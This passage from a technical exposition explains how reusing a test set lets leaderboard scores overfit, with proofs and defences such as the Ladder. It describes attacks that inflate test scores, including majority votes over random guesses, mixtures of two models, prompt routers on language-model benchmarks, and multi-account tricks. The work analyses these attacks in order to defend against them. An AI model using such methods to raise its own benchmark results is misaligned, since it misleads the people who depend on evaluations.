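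The steps may also be much larger than 1/n, because changing one example can change which model the developer chooses. If the answers are heads-heads-tails, the coin developer chooses all heads. If the first answer changes to tails, the developer chooses all tails instead, so every prediction flips. The final score is still two out of three, and changing one answer can never change the better of two scores by more than one question. But another developer might respond to a first score below half by building an unrelated model with a very different gap. A single answer could then move the final gap by many points, and the bound would be too wide to be useful.

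Small steps do not remove the bias either. McDiarmid's inequality, which follows from this example-by-example martingale, limits how far a function of independent examples is likely to be from its mean, provided no single example can change the function much. With 10,000 coin flips instead of three, the better of guessing all heads and guessing all tails has an expected score of about 50.4%, although the true accuracy of each is 50%. McDiarmid's inequality shows only that the actual score is likely to be within 1.36 points of 50.4%.

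Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, proves that concentration can even make overfitting reliable. In the paper's model, a developer submits programs that can recognize the kind of test case they are running on. All kinds are equally common in the population, but by chance some are more common than others in the test set. The developer pairs the kinds and, for each pair, uses one comparison between two programs' scores to learn which kind is more common in the test set. The final program does well on that kind and badly on the other. Compared with a program that treats all kinds alike, it has the same population score but a higher test score.

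With 10,000 test cases, 1,000 comparisons and programs that can score anything from 0 to 100 on a case, Gallego's theorem gives an expected gap of at least 2.8 points. McDiarmid's inequality then implies that the gap is at least 1.4 points with probability at least about 98%. Simulations at smaller sizes produced gaps more than four times the theorem's lower bound on the expected gap.

### Ignored scores, rankings and shared results

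The martingale argument also fails for a developer who ignores the scores and submits all heads twice. After a first score of two out of three, the expected gap of the second submission is +16.7 points, because it is the same guess on the same questions, so the drift isn't zero. But after a score of one out of three the drift is −16.7 points, and over all possible first scores it averages zero. Hoeffding's inequality still applies to each submission because both models were fixed in advance. To overfit on average, the developer has to choose models whose drift averages above zero. Shenfeld and Ligett go further, arguing that even if past answers revealed the whole data set, there would be a risk only if the analyst used that information to choose later questions.

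Publishing a ranking instead of scores may not help. If the coin developer submits all heads and all tails and learns only which did better, resubmitting the winner gives an expected score of 75%. The drift is 25 points whichever guess wins. The developer knows less than before about the final score, so the gap now also includes a surprise of +25 points if the winning guess is perfect and −8.3 points if it isn't. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study leaderboards that can rank models by many different weightings of several criteria. They prove that naming only an approximate winner can still require far more test data when submissions are adaptive. In their proof, the developer enters a model with an unknown score against one with a chosen score, sees which wins, and repeats this with new pairs to narrow down the unknown score.

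Two teams can overfit together even if each submits only once. Suppose one team publishes a paper reporting that a submission of all heads scored one out of three. The other team reads it and submits all tails. This is its first submission, but its expected score is 66.7%, the same as if it had made both submissions itself. The history therefore has to include every published result that could have influenced a developer, as well as the developer's own submissions. Dwork and colleagues were concerned about this in science, where open data leads to many interdependent studies of the same data set.

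It is hard to tell how much of a new model comes from such results and how much from general knowledge of the field. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a proposal by Arora and Zhang, who imagine explaining the model to a referee. The referee is an expert in the field but knows nothing that could have leaked through reuse of the test set. They estimate how much the model could have overfitted from the amount of information needed to describe it to this referee.

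The martingale argument still fails when the answers are kept secret. The coin developer never sees an answer and can't be certain of any after scoring two out of three, but the next submission still has a drift of 16.7 points.

Finally, an organizer might score each submission on a different random subset of one pool of questions. Earlier scores partly reveal the pool, so later subsets are not fresh samples, even though they look like them. Suppose the organizer scores each coin guess on one of the three questions, picked at random each time. The developer submits all heads, keeps it if it was right, and switches to all tails if it was wrong. The second submission has a one-in-three chance of being scored on the same question, which it is certain to answer correctly. On either of the other questions, its chance of being correct is one half. Its expected score is 66.7%, so the drift is 16.7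 points instead of 25.

Random subsets protect better when the pool is large. With 10,000 questions, the same strategy has a drift of only 0.005 points, because the organizer is unlikely to pick the same question twice. In *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, Blanc (2023) proves a general version of this result. If every answer uses a small random subset and can take only a few values, the answers reveal little about the pool. The number of examples needed then grows with the square root of the number of queries, rather than in direct proportion as it does when every query uses fresh examples. However, each score is noisy because it is based on few questions.

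### When the error is still small

Even when the martingale argument fails, the gap may be small. The coin developer always ends up with all heads or all tails, and anyone could have written down both guesses before the coins were flipped. A union bound over the two guesses therefore holds, even though the developer chose between them after seeing a score. For 10,000 questions, it gives a margin of 1.48 points, compared with 1.36 for a single guess. The expected gap is only 0.4 points. The gap in the three-question example was large because the test was small. On three questions, even a single guess fixed in advance has a Hoeffding margin of 78 points.

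Some developers who make many adaptive submissions also stay within a short list of models. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, consider a scientist who tests hypotheses on held-out data until one passes, and who learns only whether each one passes. They point out that the scientist could list the hypotheses in advance by assuming that each one fails and writing down what to try next. The hypotheses actually tested are the beginning of this list, because every result before the first success is a failure.

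The same reasoning applies to a developer who learns only whether a model beat a fixed target score and stops at the first success. If the list has 1,000 models, the union bound limits every gap to 2.3 points on 10,000 questions, the same margin as for 1,000 models chosen in advance. If the developer continues after a success, the next model may depend on when that success came, so a single list no longer covers every model the developer might submit.

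## How large the gap can become

If a developer learns only that each model has failed, the models they submit form a single list. If the developer sees exact scores, the possible submissions form a tree, because each score can lead to a different next model. Blum and Hardt use such a tree to analyze a leaderboard that publishes few scores. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) counts the possible sequences of scores from a leaderboard that publishes every score exactly. This count gives an upper bound on the gap for any developer, and a simple attack shows that the bound can't be lowered very much.

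### Counting every possible transcript

Suppose that the developer is deterministic, so that the same scores always lead to the same next model. The tree starts with f_1. On n questions a score can take n + 1 values, so n + 1 branches leave f_1, and each leads to the model that the developer would submit after that score. Another n + 1 branches leave each of those models, and so on. For k submissions, the number of models in the tree is

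N = 1 + (n+1) + (n+1)² + … + (n+1)^(k−1)

The test set determines which path the developer takes through the tree, but it doesn't affect the tree itself. Anyone who knew the developer's method could draw the whole tree before the organizer chose the questions. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to every model in it, and the union bound gives

P(some model in the tree has |gap| > ε) ≤ 2N·exp(−2nε²)

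If every model in the tree has a small gap, so does every model on the developer's path. The margin at 95% confidence is √(ln(40N)/2n), or roughly √(k·ln n/2n), compared with √(ln(40k)/2n) for k models fixed in advance. With adaptive submissions, the margin grows with √k instead of √(ln k).

The argument also covers developers who make random choices. We can treat these choices as all made before the first submission, so that for each outcome the developer is deterministic and has a single tree. The bound holds for every outcome, so it holds overall. If several teams react to one another's scores, k is their total number of submissions.

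In the running example, the margin is 6.6 points after 10 submissions, 21 after 100, and 68 after 1,000. It becomes useless at the 544th submission, when it passes 50 points.

Enlarging the test set helps surprisingly little. By the same calculation, a reused test set would need about 15.6 million questions to guarantee a margin of 2.3 points for 1,000 adaptive submissions. Using new questions for every submission would take only 10 million in total. Reuse requires more questions here because a larger test set has more possible scores, which adds branches to the tree.

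The count is pessimistic, since many branches are extremely unlikely and different branches may lead to the same model. An organizer can remove branches by publishing less information. If the leaderboard rounds scores to whole percentages, each model has at most 101 branches, and the margin after 1,000 submissions falls from 68 points to 48. If it publishes only yes or no for each submission, the margin is still 19 points. Rounding has a limited effect because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

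### Models from a class fixed in advance

Another bound doesn't depend on the number of submissions, but it requires the developer to choose every model from a class fixed before the organizer draws the test set. If G is the largest gap of any model in the class, no submission can have a gap above G, whatever scores the developer has seen.

McDiarmid's inequality shows that G is usually close to its mean. Replacing one example changes each model's test score by at most 1/n, so it changes G by at most 1/n as well. Revealing the test examples one at a time therefore gives martingale steps no larger than those for a single model chosen in advance, and the one-sided version of Azuma-Hoeffding gives

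P(G ≥ E[G] + ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

For 10,000 questions, G is at most 1.2 points above its mean with 95% confidence. The developer's choice of model can't make the steps larger, because G already accounts for every model in the class.

The mean of G can still be large. *Rademacher complexity* measures how easily the class can match random noise. Each test question is labeled +1 or −1 by a coin flip. A model's match to these labels is the sum of the labels on the questions it answers correctly, divided by n. The complexity R is the highest match in the class, averaged over the coin flips and over test sets. A class with one model has zero complexity, because the labels cancel on average. A richer class is more likely to contain a model that happens to be right mainly on the +1 questions.

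The mean of G is at most 2R. To prove this, we compare the test set with a ghost sample of the same size from the same source. The mean of G is at most the average of the largest difference between any model's test score and its ghost score. Because the samples share a source, swapping a test question with a ghost question doesn't change this average, so we can flip a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap it. The coin flips introduce the random signs, and each sample then contributes at most R to the average. With 95% confidence, every model in the class has a gap of at most 2R plus 1.2 points.

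This can be a strong guarantee. Suppose a fixed model gives each question a number, and the developer chooses only the cutoff above which the answer is "yes". On 10,000 questions, the possible cutoffs produce at most 10,001 different lists of answers. A standard bound for finite sets then limits 2R to 4.3 points, so the gap is at most 5.5 points however many cutoffs the developer tries. The tree's margin is wider than 5.5 points after only ten submissions.

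But on Kaggle the developer may submit any list of answers. However the coins land, one possible list is right on exactly the +1 questions, so R is 1/2 and the limit on the mean gap is 100 points. Large neural networks are almost as flexible. Researchers can train them to reproduce random labels on tens of thousands of pictures, so the class of everything such a network could compute gives no useful bound. The models a developer would build form a much smaller class, but nobody knows how to describe it in advance.

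De Stefani and Upfal, in *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level*, propose measuring the complexity of only the models submitted so far. Their procedure, RadaBound, starts with a permitted error ε and a permitted probability of failure δ. It draws several random lists of signs, 32 in their experiments, and keeps them throughout. For each list, it records the highest total that any submitted model has reached, and it averages these records to estimate the complexity. Freedman's inequality, applied to a martingale that reveals the test examples and then the signs, allows for error in this estimate. RadaBound then calculates an upper limit on the probability that some gap exceeds ε. It publishes the exact test score if this limit is at most δ(1−δ) and halts otherwise.

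According to their theorem, all the gaps are within ε with probability above 1 − δ as long as RadaBound has not halted. The developer may adapt freely, and nobody has to set the number of submissions beforehand. They tested the procedure on synthetic data with 500 features and 4,000 test examples. A program went through the features one by one and added each to a classifier if it improved the test score. RadaBound stopped the program before the gap exceeded ε, in several cases only shortly before. De Stefani and Upfal calculated that a rival method, which adds noise to the scores, would need about 3.7 million test examples to guarantee ten answers. However, the theorem fails against the following attack.

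### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt describe how a developer who knows nothing about the subject can still climb the leaderboard. The developer submits k lists of random guesses, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and submits a final list that gives each question the most common answer among those lists.

The math is simplest when the correct answers are fair coin flips. A list of guesses has an expected score of 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or half a percentage point for 10,000 questions. About half of the lists score above 50%, and the developer keeps these. Their scores exceed 50% by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4/√n. With 10,000 questions, each kept list therefore has about a 50.4% chance of being right on any given test question.

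Voting increases this tiny advantage. If the developer keeps K lists, the expected number of correct votes on a question is K/2 + 0.4K/√n, with a standard deviation of √K/2. The advantage grows in proportion to K, but the noise grows only with √K, so the advantage is 0.8·√(K/n) standard deviations. With 1,000 submissions, the developer keeps about 500 lists and can expect 252 correct votes on each question, with a standard deviation of 11, so the majority is right 57% of the time.

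The developer can also use the bad guesses, because on two-choice questions, switching every answer in a list that scored 49.6% produces a list that scores 50.4%. The developer can then take a vote of all 1,000 lists, which raises the final test score to 60%. For k well below n, the gap is about √(k/n)/π. Giving more weight to lists whose scores are further from 50% raises the final score to 62%. Feldman and colleagues use such weights, and their simulations also produced larger gaps than an unweighted vote.

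The population score is 50% in every case, because the votes contain no information about the answers to new questions. Blum and Hardt demonstrated this with 12,000 random answers, 4,000 for a public leaderboard and 8,000 for a private test. The final submission scored well above chance on the leaderboard and about at chance on the private test. The method works even if the developer doesn't know which questions belong to which set.

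The table compares this attack with the margins from the two union bounds. The last column assumes the developer inverts poor guesses and uses the final submission for the vote.

| Submissions | Margin if all models are fixed in advance | Margin for adaptive submissions | Expected gap from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 points | 6.6 points | 1.0 point |
| 100 | 2.0 points | 21 points | 3.2 points |
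| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 68 points | 10 points |

After ten submissions, the attack produces a smaller gap than models fixed in advance might show by chance. After 1,000, its gap is more than four times the margin for fixed models. The adaptive margin is nearly seven times the attack's gap throughout, because both grow with √(k/n) and differ only by a factor of about π·√(ln n/2). Therefore, no proof can reduce the adaptive margin's growth from √k to a logarithm of k for a leaderboard that publishes exact scores.

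Only the final submission is adaptive. The developer could write down all the random guesses before the organizer draws the test set, so the bound for fixed models covers each of them. Limiting how often developers may react to scores would not stop the attack, because the attack needs only one reaction. The final gap is nearly all drift, since anyone who knows the earlier scores can predict that the final submission will score about 60% on the test set.

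Rounding the scores doesn't stop the attack either. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack still produces a gap proportional to √(k/n) if the published scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is one percentage point in the running example. If the leaderboard rounds scores to whole percentages, the developer can keep lists that score 51% or more, invert those that score 49% or less and ignore the rest. The vote then scores about 61%. This is slightly better than the unweighted vote with exact scores, because the lists close to 50% add more noise than information. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which by the same theorem gives no protection on test sets with fewer than 10 billion examples. Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the Ladder, withstands the attack by publishing a new score only after a clear improvement.

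The attack also defeats RadaBound. Suppose the permitted error is 7 points and the permitted probability of failure is 5%. A thousand lists of random guesses match random signs no better than any other thousand fixed models would, so the estimated complexity is only about 2 points. RadaBound therefore doesn't halt, and it publishes a score for the final vote that is 10 points too high. The proof wrongly assumes the developer knows only that earlier scores were accurate to within ε. The developer also sees the scores themselves, and the attack depends on half-point differences between them.

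With enough submissions, a developer can do better than voting. The problem resembles the board game Mastermind, in which a player guesses a hidden code and learns how many positions are right. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1963 that, for two-choice questions, the scores of random guesses determine every answer once the number of guesses reaches some multiple of n/log n. Their method requires searching all possible lists of answers, but Nader Bshouty found an efficient alternative in 2009. The margin from the tree reaches 50 points, and so becomes useless, after roughly n/(2·ln n) submissions, which is within a constant factor of the number a developer would need to get a perfect score.

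### Starting from good models

Real developers don't start from random guesses, but a similar attack works with good models. Suppose two models each score 80% on both the test set and the population. They disagree on 2,000 of the 10,000 test questions, and each is right on half of those. The developer submits 1,000 mixtures, each of which picks between the two models' answers at random on every question. The developer then inverts the choices in the mixtures that scored below 80% and takes a majority vote over all 1,000.

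The mixtures differ only on the 2,000 disputed questions, so the attack has a smaller set of answers to learn. The final submission gets about 71% of those right instead of 50%, which raises the overall test score to 84.3%. Its accuracy on new questions is still 80%. Allouah and Duchi carried out this kind of attack on language-model benchmarks with "prompt routers", programs that send each question to one of two language models.

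The gain here is smaller than the 10 points from random guessing, because the developer can't improve on questions where both models give the same answer. But a gain of 4 points at 80% may matter much more on a leaderboard than 10 points at 50%. The method also resembles ordinary practice, since developers often combine several models and choose the combination by its score. In *The advantages of multiple classes*, Feldman and colleagues compare their attack to boosting, which builds an accurate model from many weak ones.

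### Freedman's paradox

Developers can unintentionally carry out a version of the attack when they choose a model's features. In 1983, David Freedman, who had proved the martingale inequality eight years earlier, simulated data in which no variable had any relation to the outcome. He picked the variables that looked promising and fitted a regression to them on the same data. The usual statistical tests then indicated a real relationship. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that the significance levels of standard tests don't account for all the analyses a researcher could have run or skipped.

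On a leaderboard, the same thing can happen with 1,000 yes-or-no features unrelated to the answers. A developer tests each feature by submitting its values as predictions, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. If the features are independent of one another, this is Blum and Hardt's attack, and the final model scores 57%. The developer may believe they have found about 500 weak but useful features.

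Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, tested this on data from a competition to predict the cognitive test results of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. They used brain-scan measurements from 628 people and split the data into training, public leaderboard and final test sets of roughly equal size. They then randomly reassigned the cognitive results within each set to remove any real relationship between them and the scans.

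For each of 300 features, they trained a model on that feature alone and submitted it to the public leaderboard. They then trained one regression on the features with the best public scores. As the number of chosen features rose from one to 30, error fell on the public leaderboard but rose on the final test set. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 random reassignments and found the same pattern.

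This happened even though they fitted the regression only to the training data. Every feature has some chance correlation with the results in the training set and another in the public set, and it scores well on the leaderboard when the two happen to agree. Choosing the best-scoring features therefore selects chance correlations that occur in both sets, and the regression adds them together. The chance correlations in the final test set are different, so each extra feature only adds noise there. Chance correlations are larger among about 200 people than among 10,000, so the small sets made the effect stronger.

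### More possible answers

Overfitting becomes harder when each question has more possible answers. If there are m equally likely answers, a random guesser scores 1/m on average, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(mn). For 10,000 questions, the standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points with ten possible answers and 0.5 with two, so a score reveals less on the ten-choice test. Learning that an answer is wrong also reveals less, because it leaves nine possibilities instead of one.

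Feldman and colleagues proved a limit on the gap by counting transcripts again, this time with a version of the concentration bound that takes account of the lower variance. When the developer has no prior knowledge of the answers, the largest possible gap is of the order of

max{√(k·ln n/(mn)), k·ln n/n}

Ignoring the logarithm, the first term is larger while k is below about n/m. In this range, the number of submissions the developer needs to reach a given gap grows at least in proportion to m. Above it, the limit allows roughly one additional correct answer per submission, regardless of the number of possible answers.

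Their efficient attack submits random guesses and then picks the most probable answer to each question, given all the scores. It reached a gap of only about √(k/(m²n)), which left it unclear whether the number of submissions needed for a given gap had to grow with m or with m². In simulations on 100,000 questions, the number of submissions the attack needed grew slightly faster than the number of possible answers.

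*Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) settled the question with a better attack. Suppose the test set has 10,000 coin-flip questions. The developer divides them into 1,000 groups of ten and submits heads for every question. The developer then switches one group at a time to tails, and the change in the score shows how many of that group's answers are heads. The final submission uses the more common answer in each group. After about 1,000 submissions, the expected test score is 62.3%, about the same as with the weighted vote.

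With more possible answers, the developer can still use groups and choose between two of the answers in each. Acharya and Suresh proved that their method reaches a gap of at least

(1/8)·√(k/(mn))

for k up to about n/(2m). This matches the limit that Feldman and colleagues had proved, apart from a logarithmic factor. The number of submissions needed therefore grows in proportion to m, so a gap that takes 100 submissions on a two-choice test takes about 500 on a ten-choice test. Acharya and Suresh also found an efficient attack for larger k. In both cases, the developer can plan every submission except the last in advance, so adapting the earlier ones as well gives no more than a logarithmic improvement.

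These rates assume that all answers to a question are equally likely. A developer who already has a good model can often rule out most of them, so m is effectively the number of plausible answers, and n is the number of questions on which the developer is unsure. A thousand-class test may therefore be only slightly harder to overfit than a two-choice test with fewer questions.

Feldman and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, using a test set of 50,000 pictures in 1,000 categories. They started with a model that classified 75.1% of the pictures correctly. When the attack used the model's estimate of how likely each category was, 5,200 submissions raised the test score by only 0.42 points. The gain rose to 1.44 points when they attacked just the 10,000 pictures on which the model was least confident, and to 3.0 points when they also limited the choice for each picture to the model's two most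 likely categories.

These were the most effective attacks they tried on ImageNet. Their theory doesn't rule out larger gains, because 5,200 submissions is far above n/m, which is 50. On 50,000 coin-flip questions, a weighted vote after the same number of submissions would produce a gap of about 12.6 points.

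## Releasing fewer scores: the Ladder and leaderboards with several criteria

The majority-vote attack needs a score for every list of random guesses, including hundreds that are far from first place. Most people who look at a leaderboard only want to know how good the best model is, so an organizer can withhold most scores without disappointing many of them. Blum and Hardt proved that this keeps a reused test set reliable for many more submissions.

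### Leaderboard error

Let R_t be the best score shown on the leaderboard after t submissions, and let p_i be the population score of the i-th model. The *leaderboard error* is the largest difference between the published best score and the true one at any time during the competition:

leaderboard error = max over t ≤ k of |R_t − max(p_1, …, p_t)|

Keeping this error small is easier than scoring every submission accurately. If the best model so far has a population score of 85% and the next submission has 60%, the organizer can keep showing 85%. The developer of the weaker model learns only that it didn't beat the best model so far.

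Hardt and Ullman, and then Steinke and Ullman, proved in 2014 that no efficient algorithm can give accurate scores to more than about n² adaptive submissions, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard to compute. This limit doesn't apply to the easier goal of keeping leaderboard error small, because a leaderboard can do that without scoring most submissions.

### How the Ladder works

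Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when a submission beats the published best by more than a step η, which the organizer chooses beforehand. For accuracy, the algorithm is:

1. Start with no published score, so that the first submission always counts as an improvement.
2. Receive a submission and compute its test score s.
3. If s is greater than R + η, where R is the published score, replace R with s rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
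4. Otherwise, leave R as it is.
5. Show R and wait for the next submission.

Here is what happens to five submissions when the step is one percentage point.

| Submission | Test score | Score needed | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.34% | none | 71% |
| 2 | 71.86% | above 72% | 71% |
| 3 | 72.61% | above 72% | 73% |
| 4 | 73.90% | above 74% | 73% |
| 5 | 74.20% | above 74% | 74% |

The developer can't tell that submission 2 did half a point better than submission 1. Submission 4 beats submission 3 by 1.3 points but gets no new score, because the Ladder had rounded submission 3 up to 73%.

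Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, noticed that the separate test in step 3 is unnecessary. An organizer can round every test score to a multiple of η and show the highest rounded score so far. A submission then has to beat the published score by about η/2 to change it. With the five submissions above, the leaderboard would show 71%, 72%, 73%, 74% and 74%. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* uses a more restrictive version with AI research agents, publishing only whether each submission improved on the best so far.

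### Few improvements, few transcripts

The proof again uses the tree of possible submissions, but this tree is much smaller. Each new published score is at least η above the last, and no score can exceed 100%, so the published score can change only about 1/η times. With a step of one percentage point, the leaderboard can show at most 101 different scores, even after a million submissions.

A Ladder transcript is determined by which submissions changed the score and what the new scores were. Each change has at most k possible places and about 1/η possible scores. The score can improve about 1/η times, so there are roughly (k/η)^(1/η) possible transcripts. With exact scores there are about n^k, because the exponent is the number of submissions instead of the number of possible improvements.

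Blum and Hardt's careful count shows that the tree contains at most 2^B models, where

B = (1/η + 2)·log₂(4k/η)

As before, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound cover every model in the tree. If all their gaps are at most ε, the best test score so far is within ε of the best population score. The published score is within η of the best test score, since the Ladder ignores smaller improvements. The leaderboard error is then at most ε + η, and

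P(leaderboard error > ε + η) ≤ exp(B + 1 − 2nε²)

A smaller step makes the published score more precise, but it allows more improvements and so more transcripts, which increases ε. For a given confidence, ε is roughly √(log(kn)/(ηn)). The best compromise makes η and ε about equal, which gives a leaderboard error of the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm, as it does for models fixed in advance. However, the error shrinks more slowly as the test set grows. Halving it takes about eight times as many questions, compared with four times as many for fixed models.

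Blum and Hardt also proved that no mechanism can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n), even if the developer chooses all the models beforehand. Suppose that k − 1 models have a population score of 50% and one is slightly better. An accurate leaderboard's score would have to rise when the better model was submitted, which would identify it. But if the model's advantage is smaller than about √(log k/n), some of the others will probably do just as well on the test set by chance, so no calculation based on that test set can reliably identify the better model.

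### The guarantee for 10,000 questions

In the running example, with 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence, Blum and Hardt's bound is lowest when the step is about 6 points. It then allows gaps of about 12 points, so it guarantees a leaderboard error of at most about 18 points, compared with 68 points for a leaderboard that publishes every exact score. A million submissions would raise Blum and Hardt's bound only to about 22 points.

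Organizers wouldn't want to run a competition on these terms, however. A leaderboard that moves in 6-point steps can't separate most serious competitors, and an 18-point guarantee doesn't rule out even the 10-point gap that the majority vote produces with exact scores.

Much of the 18-point bound comes from overcounting the possible transcripts. Zheng's version of the bound gives about 14 points. For his simplified Ladder, we can also count the transcripts exactly, because each is a list of scores that never decreases. With a step of 5 points, there are 21 possible scores, and the tree for 1,000 submissions contains C(1,020, 21) models, or about 10^43. This count lowers the bound on the error to 9.7 points.

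The same count shows what the Ladder saves on a larger test set. To guarantee an error of 2.3 points for 1,000 adaptive submissions, the organizer needs about half a million questions and a step of 1.25 points. Fresh questions for every submission would take 10 million, and a reused test set with exact scores would take 15.6 million. (Those two arrangements publish an accurate score for every submission, which the Ladder does not.)

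Zheng doubted that this was worthwhile. Leaving out constants and logarithms, he estimated that an error of one point would require a million examples. Including them raises the number to nearly five million for 1,000 submissions. An organizer with that many examples might do better to add them to the training set. Zheng also noted that the Ladder may work better than its bound suggests, since he had found no efficient attack that produced an error as large as the bound allows.

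### A step size that depends on the models

A suitable step is hard to choose before a competition starts, because early entries may differ by several points and the final leaders by a few hundredths of a point. Blum and Hardt therefore proposed a parameter-free Ladder, which sets a new step for every submission.

It compares the submission with the current leader question by question. The difference on each question is +1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the leader is right, and 0 otherwise. The leaderboard shows the new model's exact test score only if that score beats the published one by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of these differences.

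The step is small when the two models are similar. If exactly one of them is right on 400 of the 10,000 questions, s is about 0.2, and the new model needs more than 20 extra correct answers. If exactly one is right on 5,000 questions, it needs more than 70. This comparison is a paired t-test. Its threshold of one standard error corresponds to a significance level of about 15%, so a new model that is no better than the leader would pass about 15% of the time.

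This interpretation holds only for a single comparison between models chosen independently of the test set. A developer who has seen earlier scores may have chosen the new model because of chance features of the test set, and the t-test doesn't account for this. The mechanism also repeats the test at every submission without correcting for the number of attempts. Blum and Hardt therefore call their use of the test "primarily heuristic", and their theorem doesn't cover the parameter-free version.

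Zheng found a way to exploit it. A competitor submits a list that is half ones and half zeros, then changes one 1 to a 0 and one 0 to a 1. If both changes are right, the score rises by two answers. The two lists differ on only two questions, so the required step is √2, or about 1.4 answers, and the leaderboard publishes the improvement. The competitor keeps successful changes, undoes the rest, and tries another pair. If each correct answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a quarter of the pairs succeed. On 10,000 questions, 1,000 submissions therefore raise the test score by about 5 points, and the next 1,000 raise it by 5 more. The original Ladder, with a fixed step of even half a point, would not publish any of these improvements.

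### An attack and a photo competition

Blum and Hardt first tested the parameter-free version against the majority-vote attack, using 4,000 questions as they had with a leaderboard like Kaggle's. To make the attack more effective against the Ladder, they combined only the lists that had raised the published score. The Ladder's error still stayed within the range expected from the luckiest of the random lists, which is about 2.6 points for 1,000 lists on 4,000 questions.

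The attack fails because the Ladder soon stops releasing new scores. Once a lucky list has set a high score, another random list is unlikely to beat it. On average, only seven or eight of 1,000 random lists would set a new record, and fewer would do so by the required margin. A vote of so few lists has little advantage over the best of them.

For the other test, Kaggle gave Blum and Hardt the submissions to its Photo Quality Prediction competition. They ran 1,785 submissions from 200 teams through the Ladder, using 3,600 examples for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the private one. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. In the top ten, two entries changed places on the private leaderboard and three on the public one. These changes were smaller than the statistical uncertainty. When Blum and Hardt compared the top public entry with each of the next nine on the private data, only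 two differences were significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

This result shows that the Ladder doesn't distort a ranking that has little overfitting. It can't show that the Ladder prevents overfitting in a real competition, because little overfitting had occurred and the teams had chosen their submissions in response to Kaggle's scores. They would have submitted different models if they had seen the Ladder's scores instead.

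### Several accounts

The Ladder tracks one best score, but an organizer has to rank many teams. Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each team, which works only if nobody has more than one account. Alternatively, the organizer can run a Ladder for each place in the ranking and compare every new submission with first place, then second, and so on.

Zheng calculated how the bound for separate Ladders changes if a competitor has M accounts. The error is of the order of (M·log k/n)^(1/3), so additional accounts increase it much more than additional submissions do. In the extreme case, a competitor opens a new account for every submission, so each submission is its account's first. The Ladder then always publishes a score, and the majority vote works as it does on an ordinary leaderboard. The same reasoning applies to honest teams that see and use one another's scores, with M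 as the number of teams.

Competitors can still learn the test answers from a leaderboard that hides the scores and shows only the order of the teams. Zheng describes a competitor with two accounts who submits a random list of answers from the first account and the same list with one answer changed from the second. The account that ranks higher has the correct answer. The competitor then copies the better list to the lower account and changes another answer. If that account now ranks higher, the change was right. Each submission reveals another answer, until the whole list is correct. To prevent this, a leaderboard has to show teams with nearly equal scores as tied.

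### Adding noise to the Ladder

The error of the Ladder shrinks as n^(−1/3), while the best rate that Blum and Hardt could not rule out was n^(−1/2). Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, found a mechanism in between. His Shaky Ladder adds random noise to the comparison between a submission and the published best, and adds separate noise to any new score it publishes. Its leaderboard error is of the order of

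log(k)^(2/5)·log(kn)^(1/5)/n^(2/5)

Halving this error takes a little under six times as many examples, instead of eight. The proof uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one test example can affect the published results. As in the original Ladder, few submissions can beat the best score by a clear margin, so the mechanism rarely has to publish new information.

The better rate helps only on very large test sets. With the settings in the proof, a submission in the running example would have to beat the best score by about 52 points to get a new score. Hardt chose these settings to prove the theorem and notes that they may not suit practical use.

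Hardt also showed that the original Ladder's rate can't be improved without changing how it publishes scores. Suppose a developer is sure of the answers to some easy questions. They get all of these wrong in the first submission and a few more right in each later one, while guessing at random on the hard questions. Each submission sets a clear record, so the Ladder publishes its score. The developer subtracts the known contribution of the easy questions and learns how well the guesses did. This can continue for about 1/η submissions, after which a majority vote of the better guesses produces a gap of about √(1/(ηn)). A small step η allows a large gap, but a large step makes the published score imprecise, so the error is at least of the order of n^(−1/3) for any step. He proved this limit for every leaderboard whose new scores stay close to the actual test scores, a class in which he includes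 both versions of the Ladder.

The limit does not apply to the Shaky Ladder because its noise is larger than the chance differences between the scores of random guesses. In Hardt's simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n removed most of the attack's effect. With 10,000 questions, that standard deviation is 3 percentage points, which makes close results hard to compare.

Hardt conjectured that some mechanism could reach n^(−1/2), but he found a reason this would be hard to prove. Anyone can use an accurate leaderboard to score arbitrary models, by the same trick of adding easy answers until each model sets a record. Any mechanism with a better rate than the Shaky Ladder would therefore improve on the best known method for scoring every submission accurately. The question was still open in September 2026, when Allouah and Duchi listed it among the gaps in the theory.

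### Many ways to be best

All these guarantees depend on having one best score. Many benchmarks now measure several things, such as accuracy on different tasks, safety and cost, and users may weigh them differently. Allouah and Duchi studied a leaderboard on which users choose a weight for each criterion. The weights add up to 1, and the leaderboard reports the best weighted score so far. Publishing a full table of scores reveals at least as much, because anyone can calculate the weighted scores from it.

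Their example, restated in terms of accuracy, has two criteria and three models.

| Model | First criterion | Second criterion | Equal weights | Second criterion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% |

Under equal weights, model 2 beats model 1 by 10 points. Model 3 does not improve on model 2 under equal weights, but it beats both other models by at least 30 points for a user who cares only about the second criterion. Each new model is therefore best for some user by at least 10 points. A Ladder with fixed equal weights would not have counted model 3 as an improvement.

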